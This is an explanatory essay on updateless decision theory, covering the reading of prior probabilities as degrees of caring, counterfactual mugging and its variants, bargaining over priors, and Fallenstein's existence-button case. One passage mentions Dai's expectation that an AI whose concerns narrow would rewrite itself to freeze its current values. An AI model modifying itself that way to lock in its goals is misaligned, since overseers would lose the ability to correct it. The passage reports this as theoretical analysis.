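# Prior probability as a measure of caring in updateless decision theory

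## The updateless agent and four ways to read its prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent that follows it ranks whole plans by how well they do on average over every way the world might be, picks the best plan, and keeps to it whatever it later observes. Wei Dai proposed the rule on the online forum LessWrong in August 2009. Later that year he asked what the weights in this average represent, and leaned towards the unusual view that they measure how much the agent cares about each way the world might be, rather than how likely each one is.

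### Worlds, weights and plans

A possible world is a complete way things could be, including every event in its history, so "the world in which it rains today" is shorthand for the many worlds that share today's rain and differ elsewhere. A prior is the set of weights, adding up to one, that an agent gives to possible worlds before it has observed anything. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. To get the expected utility of a choice, the agent multiplies the utility of the outcome in each world by that world's weight and adds up the products. *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on making decisions this way, gives an example with money in place of utility. A traveller can buy a $10 insurance policy that would refund a $500 air fare, and puts the chance of using it at 1%. The expected refund is $5, which is less than the price, so the traveller should not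 buy the policy.

An agent that updates sets to zero the weight of every world that an observation rules out, and scales up the remaining weights until they add up to one again. Ordinary decision theory puts this step before the choice. Write P(w) for the prior weight of world w. After observing o, the ordinary agent picks the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | o) × U(w, a), summed over all worlds w,

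where P(w | o) is zero for worlds that o rules out and, for the others, P(w) divided by the total weight of the worlds still standing.

The updateless agent skips that step. It chooses among policies, a policy being a plan that fixes in advance what to do after each possible observation, and it picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

Here U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in world w if the agent follows π. When the agent observes something, it does what π prescribes for that observation. Its actions can therefore depend on what it observes, but the weights it gives to worlds never change.

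The two procedures usually agree. Suppose a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker's prior assigns 0.30 to worlds with a cloudy morning and then rain, 0.20 to cloudy and dry, 0.05 to clear and then rain, and 0.45 to clear and dry. A dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, a walk with it is worth 8 in any weather, and getting soaked is worth 0.

The ordinary walker sees clouds, drops the clear mornings and rescales the remaining probabilities, which gives rain a probability of 0.6. Taking the umbrella scores 8 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. Under a clear sky the probability of rain is only 0.1, so leaving the umbrella scores 9 against 8 and the walker leaves it. The updateless walker compares four policies before looking out of the window. Always taking the umbrella scores 8, never taking it 6.5, taking it only under a clear sky 6, and taking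 it only under clouds 0.5 × 8 + 0.45 × 10 = 8.5. The last policy scores highest, and it matches what the ordinary walker does.

The agreement arises because the sum for a policy splits into one part for cloudy mornings and one for clear mornings, and the walker's act under clouds affects only the cloudy part. Rescaling multiplies that whole part by two, which doesn't change which act is best. This assumes that what the walker would do under clouds makes no difference in the worlds where the sky is clear.

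That assumption fails when somebody else responds to what the agent would do. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the case of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a little anyway. Carrying out the threat now would only leave Alice worse off, so if she updates on the theft, she lets it go. An updateless Alice instead scores the policy "retaliate if robbed" over all worlds, including the many in which Bob foresees the retaliation and leaves her alone. If he rarely steals from people who would retaliate, this policy scores higher than letting thefts go, and she follows it even in the world where he did steal. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the pseudonymous contributor AlephNeil, describes the general pattern. Updating first and maximising afterwards is enough for a player with one move, or for a player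 with several moves who forgets nothing, so long as chance determines everything else. It fails once the game contains what he calls "telepathic robots", mechanical parts of the world that react to the player's strategy for a situation before the player reaches it.

After being robbed, Alice knows she is not in a world where Bob left her alone, but she still gives those worlds weight when she decides what to do. One could describe her as honouring a commitment she would have wanted to make before she knew this, or as still caring what happens in those worlds. Dai's account of the prior uses the second description, and his first statement of the theory already contained the material for it.

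### How Dai first stated the rule

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* appeared on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and did not use the name UDT. Five months earlier, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, had introduced counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about paying in one world for a reward in another. Dai (2009) takes the standpoint of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai asked what follows from S returning one output rather than another. The choice affects every program that runs S as a subroutine and every program that contains something logically equivalent to S, such as a perfect simulation of it. He then treated the physical universe as one of these programs. Since the agent does not know which program its universe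 corresponds to, it needs preferences about a whole list of them.

Dai introduced the weights as part of the agent's preferences. He wrote that if what the agent wants in one program does not depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each can represent those preferences. The simple formula above is a convenient special case that requires this independence. Without it, the agent needs a single utility function over all the histories together. For example, no set of weights on separate worlds can capture the preferences of someone who wants a dying language to survive in at least one world and does not much mind whether it also survives in a second.

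The procedure never sets a weight to zero. On receiving X, the agent may work out that certain programs never feed X to S and do not otherwise depend on its answer. It can ignore these programs because they contribute the same amount whatever it does. Dai used an urn example to show that this is enough to recover ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability for red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score over all 3,628,800 possible orders of the balls is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run the agent stated 1/2, then 4/9 after a red ball, then 3/8 after another, as an updating agent would.

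A flaw in the first version shows why the formula ranges over policies rather than single acts. That version chose the best output for the input it actually received. Dai had assumed that this would produce the best overall policy, but he later found a counterexample, as he explains in a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*, a much later series on the theory. The LessWrong article gives a simple case of the same kind. Somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent seeing the other face would have chosen differently. An agent that optimises one output at a time may choose $10 because it suspects that its counterpart will, whereas one that chooses a whole policy takes $20 on both faces.

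McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions. In the repaired one, UDT1.1, the agent scores each mapping f from inputs to outputs by

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all combinations E of histories of the programs,

where M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run through the histories E if the agent implemented f. Dai calls the source of these probabilities the agent's "mathematical intuition", and he left open how it should work. The weights on worlds sit inside U, and the uncertainty about what a given policy would lead to sits in M. A view on which the weights express concern therefore does not turn every probability into concern. The agent still has beliefs, in the plain sense, about what follows from what.

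### Four readings of the weights

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai (2009) lists four interpretations he had held at one time or another, and the problem he saw with each.

The mainstream reading is the belief reading, on which only one possible world is real and the weights express beliefs about which one. Dai has three objections. It seems arbitrary that this world is real and not another. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we would have to be very lucky to be here at all. And since we know nothing about any process that picks out the real world, we have no basis for choosing one set of weights over another. A defender could answer the first objection by saying that some world had to be real and that the choice needs no reason, but this does not help with the third.

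Suppose instead that all possible worlds are real and the weights express beliefs about which of them I am in. Then nobody has to explain why one world was singled out. But before any observation I have no reason to think I am in one world rather than another, which suggests equal weights, and equal weights are impossible. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked why, since we give each of the four results of two coin tosses 25%. Dai replied by imagining one possible world for each integer. The weights must sum to one, but infinitely many equal weights sum to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero. Other readers proposed spreading the weight evenly over a continuum, as one does with a random point on a line. The reply was that one can stretch a continuum into another with exactly as many points, and an even spread on the first becomes uneven on the second, so whether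 a spread is even depends on how one chooses to measure distances between worlds.

On the degree-of-reality reading, worlds exist to different degrees, and the weights represent how real each one is. A world's degree of reality is also called its "measure" or its share of "reality fluid". Dai sees the same two problems here as with a single real world. It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and before observing anything we have no information about whatever determines how real each world is.

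That leaves the caring reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much I care about each. One reader explained that if I call a coin fair, I care equally about my selves that see heads and my selves that see tails. This reading is possible because the weights enter the formula only multiplied by utilities, as Dai notes in a parenthesis. Suppose one world has weight 0.8 and a choice there makes a difference of 5 units of utility, while a second world has weight 0.2 and a difference of 20. Each contributes 4. If both worlds instead have weight 0.5 and a difference of 8, each still contributes 4, so the agent chooses in the same way. The arithmetic does not determine how much of a product comes from the weight and how much from the utility. Utility already expresses what the agent values, and the formula allows the weight to do so as well.

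If probability measures care, it is unclear what someone means who sees tails, still cares about the heads worlds, and says the coin came up tails with probability close to one. The suggestion in the discussion was that an everyday probability combines how much I care about a world with how much I think I can influence it by acting on my values. Dai referred the questioner to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the agent ignores the worlds its present act cannot affect but cares about them as much as before.

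Dai admits that the caring reading is also arbitrary, because nothing seems to dictate which worlds to care about more, but he suggests that "perhaps this is less of a problem because I'm 'allowed' to have arbitrary values." He also offers a less cheerful view, that the reading adds one more hard problem to those we call values, where perhaps nobody will ever solve it.

### The argument from arbitrariness

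He leans towards care because arbitrariness turns up everywhere and does the least harm in values. A prior should represent total ignorance, since the agent has not observed anything yet, but any definite set of weights contains information.

His example is the universal prior, the best-known attempt at a neutral starting point, which dates from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Imagine feeding an endless tape of random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The weight of a world is the chance that the machine prints that world's history. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing at the start of the tape, and a particular 20-bit program has a chance of about 1 in a million, so this simplicity weighting gives most of the weight to worlds with short descriptions. The weights also depend on the choice of machine. There are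 infinitely many universal machines, and a history that one prints from a short program may need a longer program on another. Choosing a machine therefore favours some worlds over others, and Dai asks where the information for that choice came from.

Dai thinks that tracing the prior to evolution, which has presumably built some useful expectations into our genes, only moves the problem back. We can trust an inherited prior only to the extent that evolution worked like Bayesian updating, which needs a prior of its own, and that prior would again have to represent total ignorance.

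This comparative argument is not very strong by itself. It shows that if the weights are degrees of concern, the lack of a unique correct prior is no more of a problem than the lack of a unique correct taste in music, but it gives no positive evidence that they are. I think Dai's second consideration, that the caring reading fits well with UDT, is stronger. On that reading, expected utility with updating looks like an approximation that works in most situations.

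Setting a world's weight to zero works as a shortcut when the agent cannot affect that world, but it fails in cases like Alice's, where the agent can.

### Trade without contact, and two questions

Acausal trade is the hardest test of this reading. It is an exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of the other. Suppose one agent wants forests and lives in a world where libraries are easy to build and trees hardly grow, while another wants libraries and lives in a world where the reverse holds. Each can predict the other well enough to work out that the other will make what it wants only if it does the same in return. So the first builds libraries and the second plants forests. The first agent gets its trees in a world it will never see, so whether they are worth anything to it depends on the weight it gives that world.

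This raises the question of whether existence still matters. As Dai states the caring reading, all possible worlds are real, so the partner and the trees exist. But the formula has no separate term for existence, so a world with positive weight contributes the same amount to the sum whether or not it exists. Dai had already moved toward this view in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he allowed that we might have direct preferences about mathematical structures, "in which case there is no need for them to exist 'physically'". If that is right, an agent could have reason to trade with a partner who does not exist. Many people will take this implication as a reason to doubt the reading, but some of its supporters accept it.

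The other question is whether the reading itself is defensible. A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether, on this view, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste, since a god exists in some possible worlds. One reply was that choosing the initial weights does become a job for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is, but that thinking something still does not make it true, because the right beliefs and decisions depend "in a lawful way" on the agent's preferences. This constrains how an agent reasons once its weights are set, but it leaves only a moral argument to offer someone whose weights favoured the creationist's worlds from the start.

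## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a world that did not happen

Counterfactual mugging is the standard example of a choice on which updating and updateless agents disagree. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes a being called Omega, which never lies and can work out what you would do in situations that never arise. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin landed tails, it is asking you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would hand over the $100 on tails. You knew nothing about the offer before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

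### The sums before and after the toss

Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. An agent that has seen tails and updated gives heads zero weight, so it evaluates paying as a loss of $100.

Nesov points out that someone who had known about the deal in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega. Paying would then be cheaper than refusing on tails. You never had that chance, so whether you pay depends only on what he calls your "ritual of cognition". According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, a follower of UDT pays, but a follower of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their effects, refuses. So does a follower of evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they are evidence for.

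Let w be the weight an agent gives to the heads world when it decides, and 1 − w the weight it gives to the tails world. Paying is worth w × 10,000 − (1 − w) × 100, which is positive when w is more than 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. The updating agent has w = 0 and the updateless agent has w = 0.5, but any agent that gives the heads world at least 1% of the total weight should pay.

Such a small amount of concern is enough because the prize is large. Dai later considered a variant in which the prize is only $101. Paying is then worth w × 101 − (1 − w) × 100, so w must exceed 100/201, or about 0.4975, for the agent to pay. A fully updateless agent still pays, for an average gain of 50 cents, but one that cares slightly less about the heads world keeps its $100.

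### Agents that are partly updateless

An agent can also fall between the updateless and updating extremes. Let d be the fraction of its original concern for the heads world that an agent keeps after it sees tails. An updateless agent has d = 1, and an updating agent has d = 0. The agent pays if d times the prize is more than $100, so d must be above 0.01 with Nesov's original prize and above about 0.99 with Dai's $101 prize. An agent that keeps half of its concern therefore pays in Nesov's case and refuses in Dai's.

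Dai takes such agents seriously because of a puzzle about selfishness. People seem to care about themselves more than others, yet nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011) suggests that an agent might start out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. After seeing tails, this agent refuses to pay because it no longer cares about its counterpart who saw heads. Dai has also suggested a mixture, in which only the self-regarding part of an agent's concern narrows in this way. Such an agent would not give up $100 so that its counterpart could have $101, but it might if Omega had promised the $101 to a hospital.

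Agents like these disagree with their earlier selves. Before the toss, an agent whose concern will narrow still has w at 0.5 and wants its later self to pay. Even in the $101 variant, it would spend up to 50 cents on a device that forced its later self to pay. Dai expects that an AI of this kind would rewrite itself to freeze the concerns it has at that moment, which after tails would keep w at 0. A person might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return to the earlier concerns, which would restore w to 0.5. However, someone who returns to the concerns he had before his first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai does not say which response is right.

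A case from the discussion under his post shows that the disagreement has little to do with whether the other party exists. Somebody is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person wants the chooser to give the other copy two units, since both copies will be continuations of him. Afterwards, a chooser who cares only about itself takes the one unit. Both copies are real, so the preference changes only because the chooser no longer cares about the other copy.

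### What to tell someone who has seen tails

The case for paying once the coin has landed tails depends on how we read the prior. On the belief reading, only one world is real, and the person facing Omega now knows it is the tails world, so nobody will ever receive the $10,000. A defender of paying must therefore explain why she should keep to a plan whose beneficiary does not exist.

The usual explanation for paying is that it is better to be the kind of person who pays. One reader of Nesov's post asked people to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega had told them they were getting nothing, because they would have refused on tails. They would wish they were the kind of person who pays, and that kind of person pays when the coin lands tails. Another reader answered that Omega had already tossed the coin and he had lost. The explanation does show why an agent should want, before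 the toss, to be disposed to pay. But it gives her a reason to pay now only if she accepts that a good plan still binds her after the outcome that made it good has failed to occur, which the second reader denied.

Another defence of paying is that the beneficiary might exist. Omega might predict her choice by simulating her, and for all she knows she is the simulation, in which case the coin landed heads and her choice decides whether the real person outside gets $10,000. If she thinks the chance of this is above 0.0099 and cares about the person outside, she should pay even though she updates. But Omega could make its prediction without a simulation, and the number of simulations can distort the calculation. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, pays only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations on heads to make sure of its prediction. The deal loses 50 cents on average. Yet if she thinks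 she is equally likely to be the real person or either simulation, paying seems to be worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33.

Suppose next that all possible worlds are real and the weights express her beliefs about which one she is in. Her counterpart in the heads world then exists, but she knows she isn't that counterpart, so her weight for heads is zero. If she still uses 0.5, the number must represent something other than a belief about where she is. The obvious candidate is how much she cares about what happens to her counterpart, which is the caring reading.

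On the degree-of-reality reading, the payment can have a real benefit, but only if the heads worlds have enough reality. Nesov seems to have foreseen this reply. In a postscript he asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that even if quantum physics splits the universe into many branches, it lands tails in nearly all of them. If those branches are all that exists, the heads worlds may well have less than the 0.0099 they need. A defender has to appeal to worlds beyond the branches of our universe.

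On the caring reading, her concern for the heads world never depended on believing that the coin landed heads, so learning that it landed tails does not change that concern.

As an argument for paying, however, this nearly restates its conclusion. Saying that she still cares enough about the heads world to give up $100 is saying that her w is above 0.0099, which is what we were trying to persuade her of. If she looks at the coin and finds that she doesn't care what happens on heads, her w is zero. The caring reading then gives her no reason to start caring, and it implies that she is right to refuse. The reading does show that someone who pays need not be confused, since she can pay while being quite certain that the coin landed tails.

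High stakes make it harder to believe that people have such concerns. One reader of Nesov's post imagined that Omega would have filled ten regions as large as our observable universe with everything humanity could want, and now asks you to destroy this one. If each outcome has a weight of 0.5, agreeing to destroy it gives the higher weighted total. Someone who cannot accept this may doubt that Omega is telling the truth, as other readers did, but Nesov's case assumes that it is. The remaining objection is that the people here are real and the others are not, but the caring reading's formula does not take that difference into account.

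A symmetric version of the puzzle does give the refuser a reason to reconsider. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that stops caring about the other result once it sees the coin refuses both times and gains nothing, while an agent that pays both times gains $9,900 either way. Any fixed weight on heads between 0.0099 and 0.9901 leads to paying both times, so the updating agent does worse because its weights change. A selfish agent might still pay if it is sure that it will act the same way in both cases, but asking for $200 instead of $100 for one result removes that certainty. This is an argument for keeping the weights fixed, and it works equally well whether they measure belief or concern.

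### Paying for ever on one coin

Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) makes the payment recur. After you first pay, Omega returns every week forever with the same request, based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that you would pay on tails.

An updateless agent pays every time. Demski assumes that each dollar is worth the same as the last and that the agent discounts later weeks to keep the total finite. Discounting shrinks each week's payment and prize by the same factor, so the calculation still favors paying in week 100. By then the agent has given away $10,000 for the sake of a counterpart who would have received a million. Demski expects that many readers who were happy to pay at first will by then feel foolish about spending so much on a heads world "that never was".

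If a fresh coin were tossed each week, this doubt would hardly arise, because an agent who paid would collect the prize in about half the weeks. Here the agent never collects. Demski makes the winning world even more remote by replacing the coin with a binary digit of pi that you have not calculated. If the digit comes out against you, the world in which you would have won is mathematically impossible. One reader said he would always pay on the coin but leaned towards never paying on the digit, since a universe with a different value of pi would contradict everything else he knew. To justify paying on the digit, a defender of the caring reading would have to extend concern to some impossible worlds as well as possible ones.

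Other readers saw no new difficulty in the repetition. One compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and on the caring reading this seems right. Paying requires the same weight on the heads world every week, 0.0099. An agent that begins at 0.5 and eventually stops paying must have cut its concern for the heads world to a hundredth or less of what it was, though all that has happened in the meantime is that it has paid some money. An agent's concerns can expire, but it is odd to call this learning, since the agent knew from the first week that the coin had landed tails.

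### Why an updateless agent may fail to learn

Demski uses the repeated case to introduce a wider objection, that an agent which never revises its weights may never learn what kind of world it lives in. An updateless agent does respond to evidence in one sense, as the walker with the umbrella did. But far-fetched possibilities in its prior never lose their influence, however much evidence the agent sees against them.

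In his Lizard World example, your prior gives a 50% chance to being born on Earth and a 50% chance to being born in a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. You find yourself on Earth and Omega asks for $100. By your prior, paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards give. If they give more than $4,950, you refuse, even though you can see that you are on Earth. The same problem arises with a smaller weight on the lizards if their reward is large enough. At a weight of one in a thousand, they need to offer a little under $5 million.

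A reader of Nesov's post invented a similar character, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the prior gives No-mega a weight of p and Omega a weight of 1 − p, paying is best when (1 − p) × 4,950 exceeds p × 10,000, or when p is below about 0.33. One participant thought No-mega irrelevant, because once you have met Omega you know it exists, while No-mega is still very unlikely. Another replied that an updateless agent may not reason this way, since its weights were set before it met either of them.

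Updating agents may be no better off. In a comment on Demski's essay, a reader described a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. An updating agent with a high prior for this god would go without apples all its life. Demski replied that such an agent can at least lose confidence in the god as evidence comes in, whereas for an updateless agent only the prior weight counts. Others suggested that for every world that rewards updating, there may be another that punishes it. Demski granted that he had overstated the problem, but he does not expect everything to cancel out.

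Demski's condition of Eventual Learning makes the demand for learning precise. Let P₀ be the prior and Pₙ the result of updating it on the first n observations. Under this condition, the agent always follows UDT, but with Pₙ in place of P₀, and n grows without limit as time passes. The agent therefore updates on old observations but not on recent ones. It pays Omega until the toss is among the first n observations, then stops. Demski does not insist that a rational agent must satisfy this condition, and he has an imaginary critic object that an agent that will stop caring about a world later has a reason now to rewrite itself so that it won't. He replied in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions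 of updateless decision theory, which weakens his reply, at least under the conditions they study.

The caring reading changes what is wrong in Lizard World. If the weights are degrees of concern, an agent that refuses Omega for the lizards' sake is doing what it cares about most, and evidence that it lives on Earth doesn't change that. Few people would accept this about themselves, which suggests that such a prior does not describe their concerns. They could be wrong about their own weights and later learn more about them. Demski similarly suggests that a machine unsure which of two priors its human designers hold should learn which one it is, rather than compromise between them forever. On the caring reading, this is learning what one cares about. Such learning could reduce the weight on Lizard World, but it gives no reason to stop paying when the coin lands tails, because seeing tails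 teaches you nothing about how much you care about the world where it landed heads.

### The prior as the result of a bargain

Demski also offers a way to limit the payments without updating, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor. The method divides the prior into hypotheses, here heads and tails, and treats each as a party negotiating over the agent's policy. The resulting deal determines their weights. Nash bargaining, a standard solution in game theory, selects the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal.

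In Demski's toy example, Omega will come five times, the agent starts with $500, and both sides have nothing without a deal. The last column below shows the weight on heads implied by each stage of the bargain. An extra dollar on heads raises the product of the two sides' wealth by the amount held on tails, and vice versa, so the weight on heads is the tails wealth divided by the combined wealth.

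| Payments made | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product | Implied weight on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | 0.037 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | 0.014 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | 0.007 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | 0.002 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice. Paying is worthwhile only while the weight on heads is above 0.0099, and a third payment would push it below that threshold and slightly reduce the product. If the agent had given each side a fixed weight of 0.5 and valued every dollar equally, it would have paid all five times.

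On the caring reading, the agent seems to care less about a world as that world gets richer. But the same choices are possible with weights fixed at 0.5. Maximising the product of two amounts is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms, so an agent with fixed weights would also pay twice if its utility were logarithmic, with money mattering less to it the more it had. Once again, the products of weight and utility do not determine the weights and utilities separately.

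The result depends heavily on the assumption that each side has nothing without a deal. Suppose instead that the fallback is the policy of an updating agent, which keeps its $500 either way. The tails side then loses from any payment and gets nothing in return, so it agrees to none. Demski admits that a single mugging gives the two sides no reason to bargain, and he has to imagine it as part of a larger agreement. His later and more concrete proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), nevertheless uses the updating policy as its fallback. With that fallback, the agent refuses to pay Omega anything if heads and tails are separate parties. It does pay if a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, because paying is worth $4,950 to that hypothesis. Whether the agent helps the heads world at all therefore depends on how one divides up the prior.

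Demski meant this proposal for a different problem, in which it matters whether the prior measures belief or care. Suppose people build a very capable machine and are unsure, at even odds, whether they value puppies or rainbows. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose also that on either hypothesis they want the same thing in both possible worlds, the one where people turn out to value puppies and the one where they turn out to value rainbows. An updateless machine gets an average of 100 from making rainbows in both worlds, 90 from making puppies in both, and 95 from giving each world what its people value. So it always makes rainbows, even after discovering that its makers value puppies. The bargain rules this out, because the puppy hypothesis must do at least as well as it would with an updating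 machine.

A reader objected that always making rainbows is the right answer here. If which world is actual makes no difference under either hypothesis, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that the even split represents what the people prefer. If it represents their uncertainty about which values are truly theirs, he thinks always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe. The right policy therefore depends on whether the even split expresses concern or ignorance. This makes it hard to read every weight in a prior as care, since people can be ignorant of their own values too.

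### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent may never have thought of a possibility, which is a deeper kind of ignorance than giving it a badly chosen weight. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK (2023) propose in *Open-minded updatelessness* that the agent should then revise its prior while remaining updateless about what it observes. They worry that AI systems might commit to plans early, to gain an advantage over rivals, before thinking of everything relevant.

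The game of Chicken illustrates this. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. One driver can predict the other perfectly and moves first. The second driver adopts the policy of daring whatever happens, because a sensible predictor will foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor dare, and realises for the first time that some predictors might dare no matter what. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what weight she should have given to such predictors at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the plan that would then have been best. She swerves if that weight is large enough.

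This differs from updating because the driver adds worlds to her list and reweights the whole list, without dropping the sensible predictors, even if she thinks she may not be facing one. How to reweight is an open question. One rule Macé and colleagues discuss keeps the ratios between the old weights. If heads and tails had 0.5 each and a newly imagined world gets 0.2, heads and tails would then have 0.4 each. Under this rule, an agent that paid Omega before keeps paying unless the new world gives it a reason not to, as No-mega's would. Seeing tails changes nothing, because the agent had thought of tails from the start. The proposal can handle worlds missing from the prior, but it does not stop the weekly payments on a settled coin.

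The caring reading fits the discovery of a new possibility well. Someone who first hears of a distant people in need, and finds that she cares about them, divides her efforts differently, but she has not learned that she was wrong to care about her neighbours. On the belief reading, it is harder to say what probability an agent should have given to something she had never conceived of.

The drawback of open-mindedness is that other agents can influence the driver by choosing what she becomes aware of. A sensible predictor who knows that she is open-minded may dare on purpose, so that she thinks of the reckless kind and swerves. A critic in the discussion described the same trick with threats: someone makes a threat of a sort you had never imagined, you revise your prior to include people who do such things, and by the revised prior you should have given in. Macé and colleagues reply that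 you would have wanted to give in if you had known about such people from the beginning. They prefer an agent that is sometimes open to this kind of exploitation to one that ignores what it has come to understand. If the prior measures caring, the rival has changed what the driver cares about just by getting her to think of a kind of world that had not occurred to her.

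## A button that decides whether you exist: updating redescribed as indifference

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for the $100 on tails whatever the agent would do. The agent's policy determines whether it gets the prize, but not whether it exists. Benja Fallenstein, a LessWrong writer who had just set out a simplified updateless rule in *SUDT* (2014), then described a case in which the policy does determine whether the agent exists, and used it to argue that updating on your own existence can go badly wrong.

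Omega tells you that it abducted you in 2014 and put you into suspension, and that the year is now 2100. It hands you a box with a red button. Pressing the button costs you a dollar and does nothing else. (Fallenstein first used a far worse penalty, and later agreed that a dollar would make the same point.) Omega says you have the button because either humanity flourished and Omega predicted that you would press it, or humanity died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise it would still have woken you, but without a button. If humanity has died out, you have no way to restart it.

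### Three verdicts

Suppose the prior gives flourishing and extinction 0.5 each, and Omega's predictions fail 1% of the time. That makes four possible worlds, and your policy determines in which of them you hold the button. Let a flourishing humanity be worth 1,000, an extinct one 0, and the dollar 1.

| World | Prior weight | If you would press | If you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourished, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
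| Humanity flourished, Omega errs | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Humanity died out, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity died out, Omega errs | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

Under the updateless rule, pressing scores 499.5 and refusing scores 500, so you should refuse. Humanity's fate is the same whether or not you press. The scores differ only because pressing loses you a dollar in half of all cases.

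Suppose you update on holding the button. For each policy, you keep only the worlds in which that policy gets you a button and rescale their weights. If you press, humanity has flourished with probability 0.99, and the score is 0.99 × 999 − 0.01 × 1 = 989. If you refuse, that probability is 0.01, and the score is 10. So you press, apparently saving humanity for a dollar. Fallenstein calls this rule naive Bayesian decision theory and thinks its answer is plainly wrong, since nothing you do in 2100 affects whether humanity survived.

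The naive rule goes wrong here because it treats your choice as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory does. An agent that updates but ranks acts only by their effects would refuse to press the button, because the only effect of pressing it is losing a dollar. The case is therefore a problem for updating combined with evidential reasoning, and a causal reasoner can ignore it.

One reader thought that pressing was still right, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box and leave a smaller, visible sum behind. Another reader replied by asking what you would commit to before the scenario began. Committing to take one box leads the predictor to fill it, whereas committing to press only changes the circumstances in which Omega hands you the button.

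### Indifference in place of updating

The problem may be how the naive rule updates. Fallenstein considered a more principled version, pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, which keeps the prior unchanged and sets utility to zero in every world where you don't exist as an observer. Here "you" means the mind making this decision with the button in its hand, so a version of you that Omega woke without a button doesn't count.

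Only the cells marked "Button" now contribute to the score. Pressing scores 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5, and refusing scores 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. You press again, but for a different reason. You accept that pressing can't save humanity, but you have stopped caring about the worlds where nobody is in your position, and if you are a presser, nearly all the worlds you still care about are good.

Both scores are exactly half of what the naive rule gave. To see why, write e(w, π) for a number that is 1 if someone is in your present situation in world w when you follow policy π, and 0 otherwise. The naive rule ranks policies by

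[Σ P(w) × e(w, π) × U(w, π)] ÷ [Σ P(w) × e(w, π)], each summed over all worlds w.

The pseudo-Bayesian rule ranks them by the first bracket alone. If your existence doesn't depend on your choice, e(w, π) is the same for every policy, and so is the second bracket. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the two rules always agree. In the button case, e(w, π) varies with the policy, but the second bracket is 0.5 for both policies, so the rules still agree.

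In most decisions, including the umbrella decision and the one Omega poses after tails, whether you exist doesn't depend on what you choose. In these decisions, a person who updates behaves exactly like one who keeps her prior forever and cares nothing for worlds that don't contain her as she now is. A comment on Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* makes a similar observation, that excluding worlds where you don't exist is a kind of updating that doesn't change your behaviour in normal situations.

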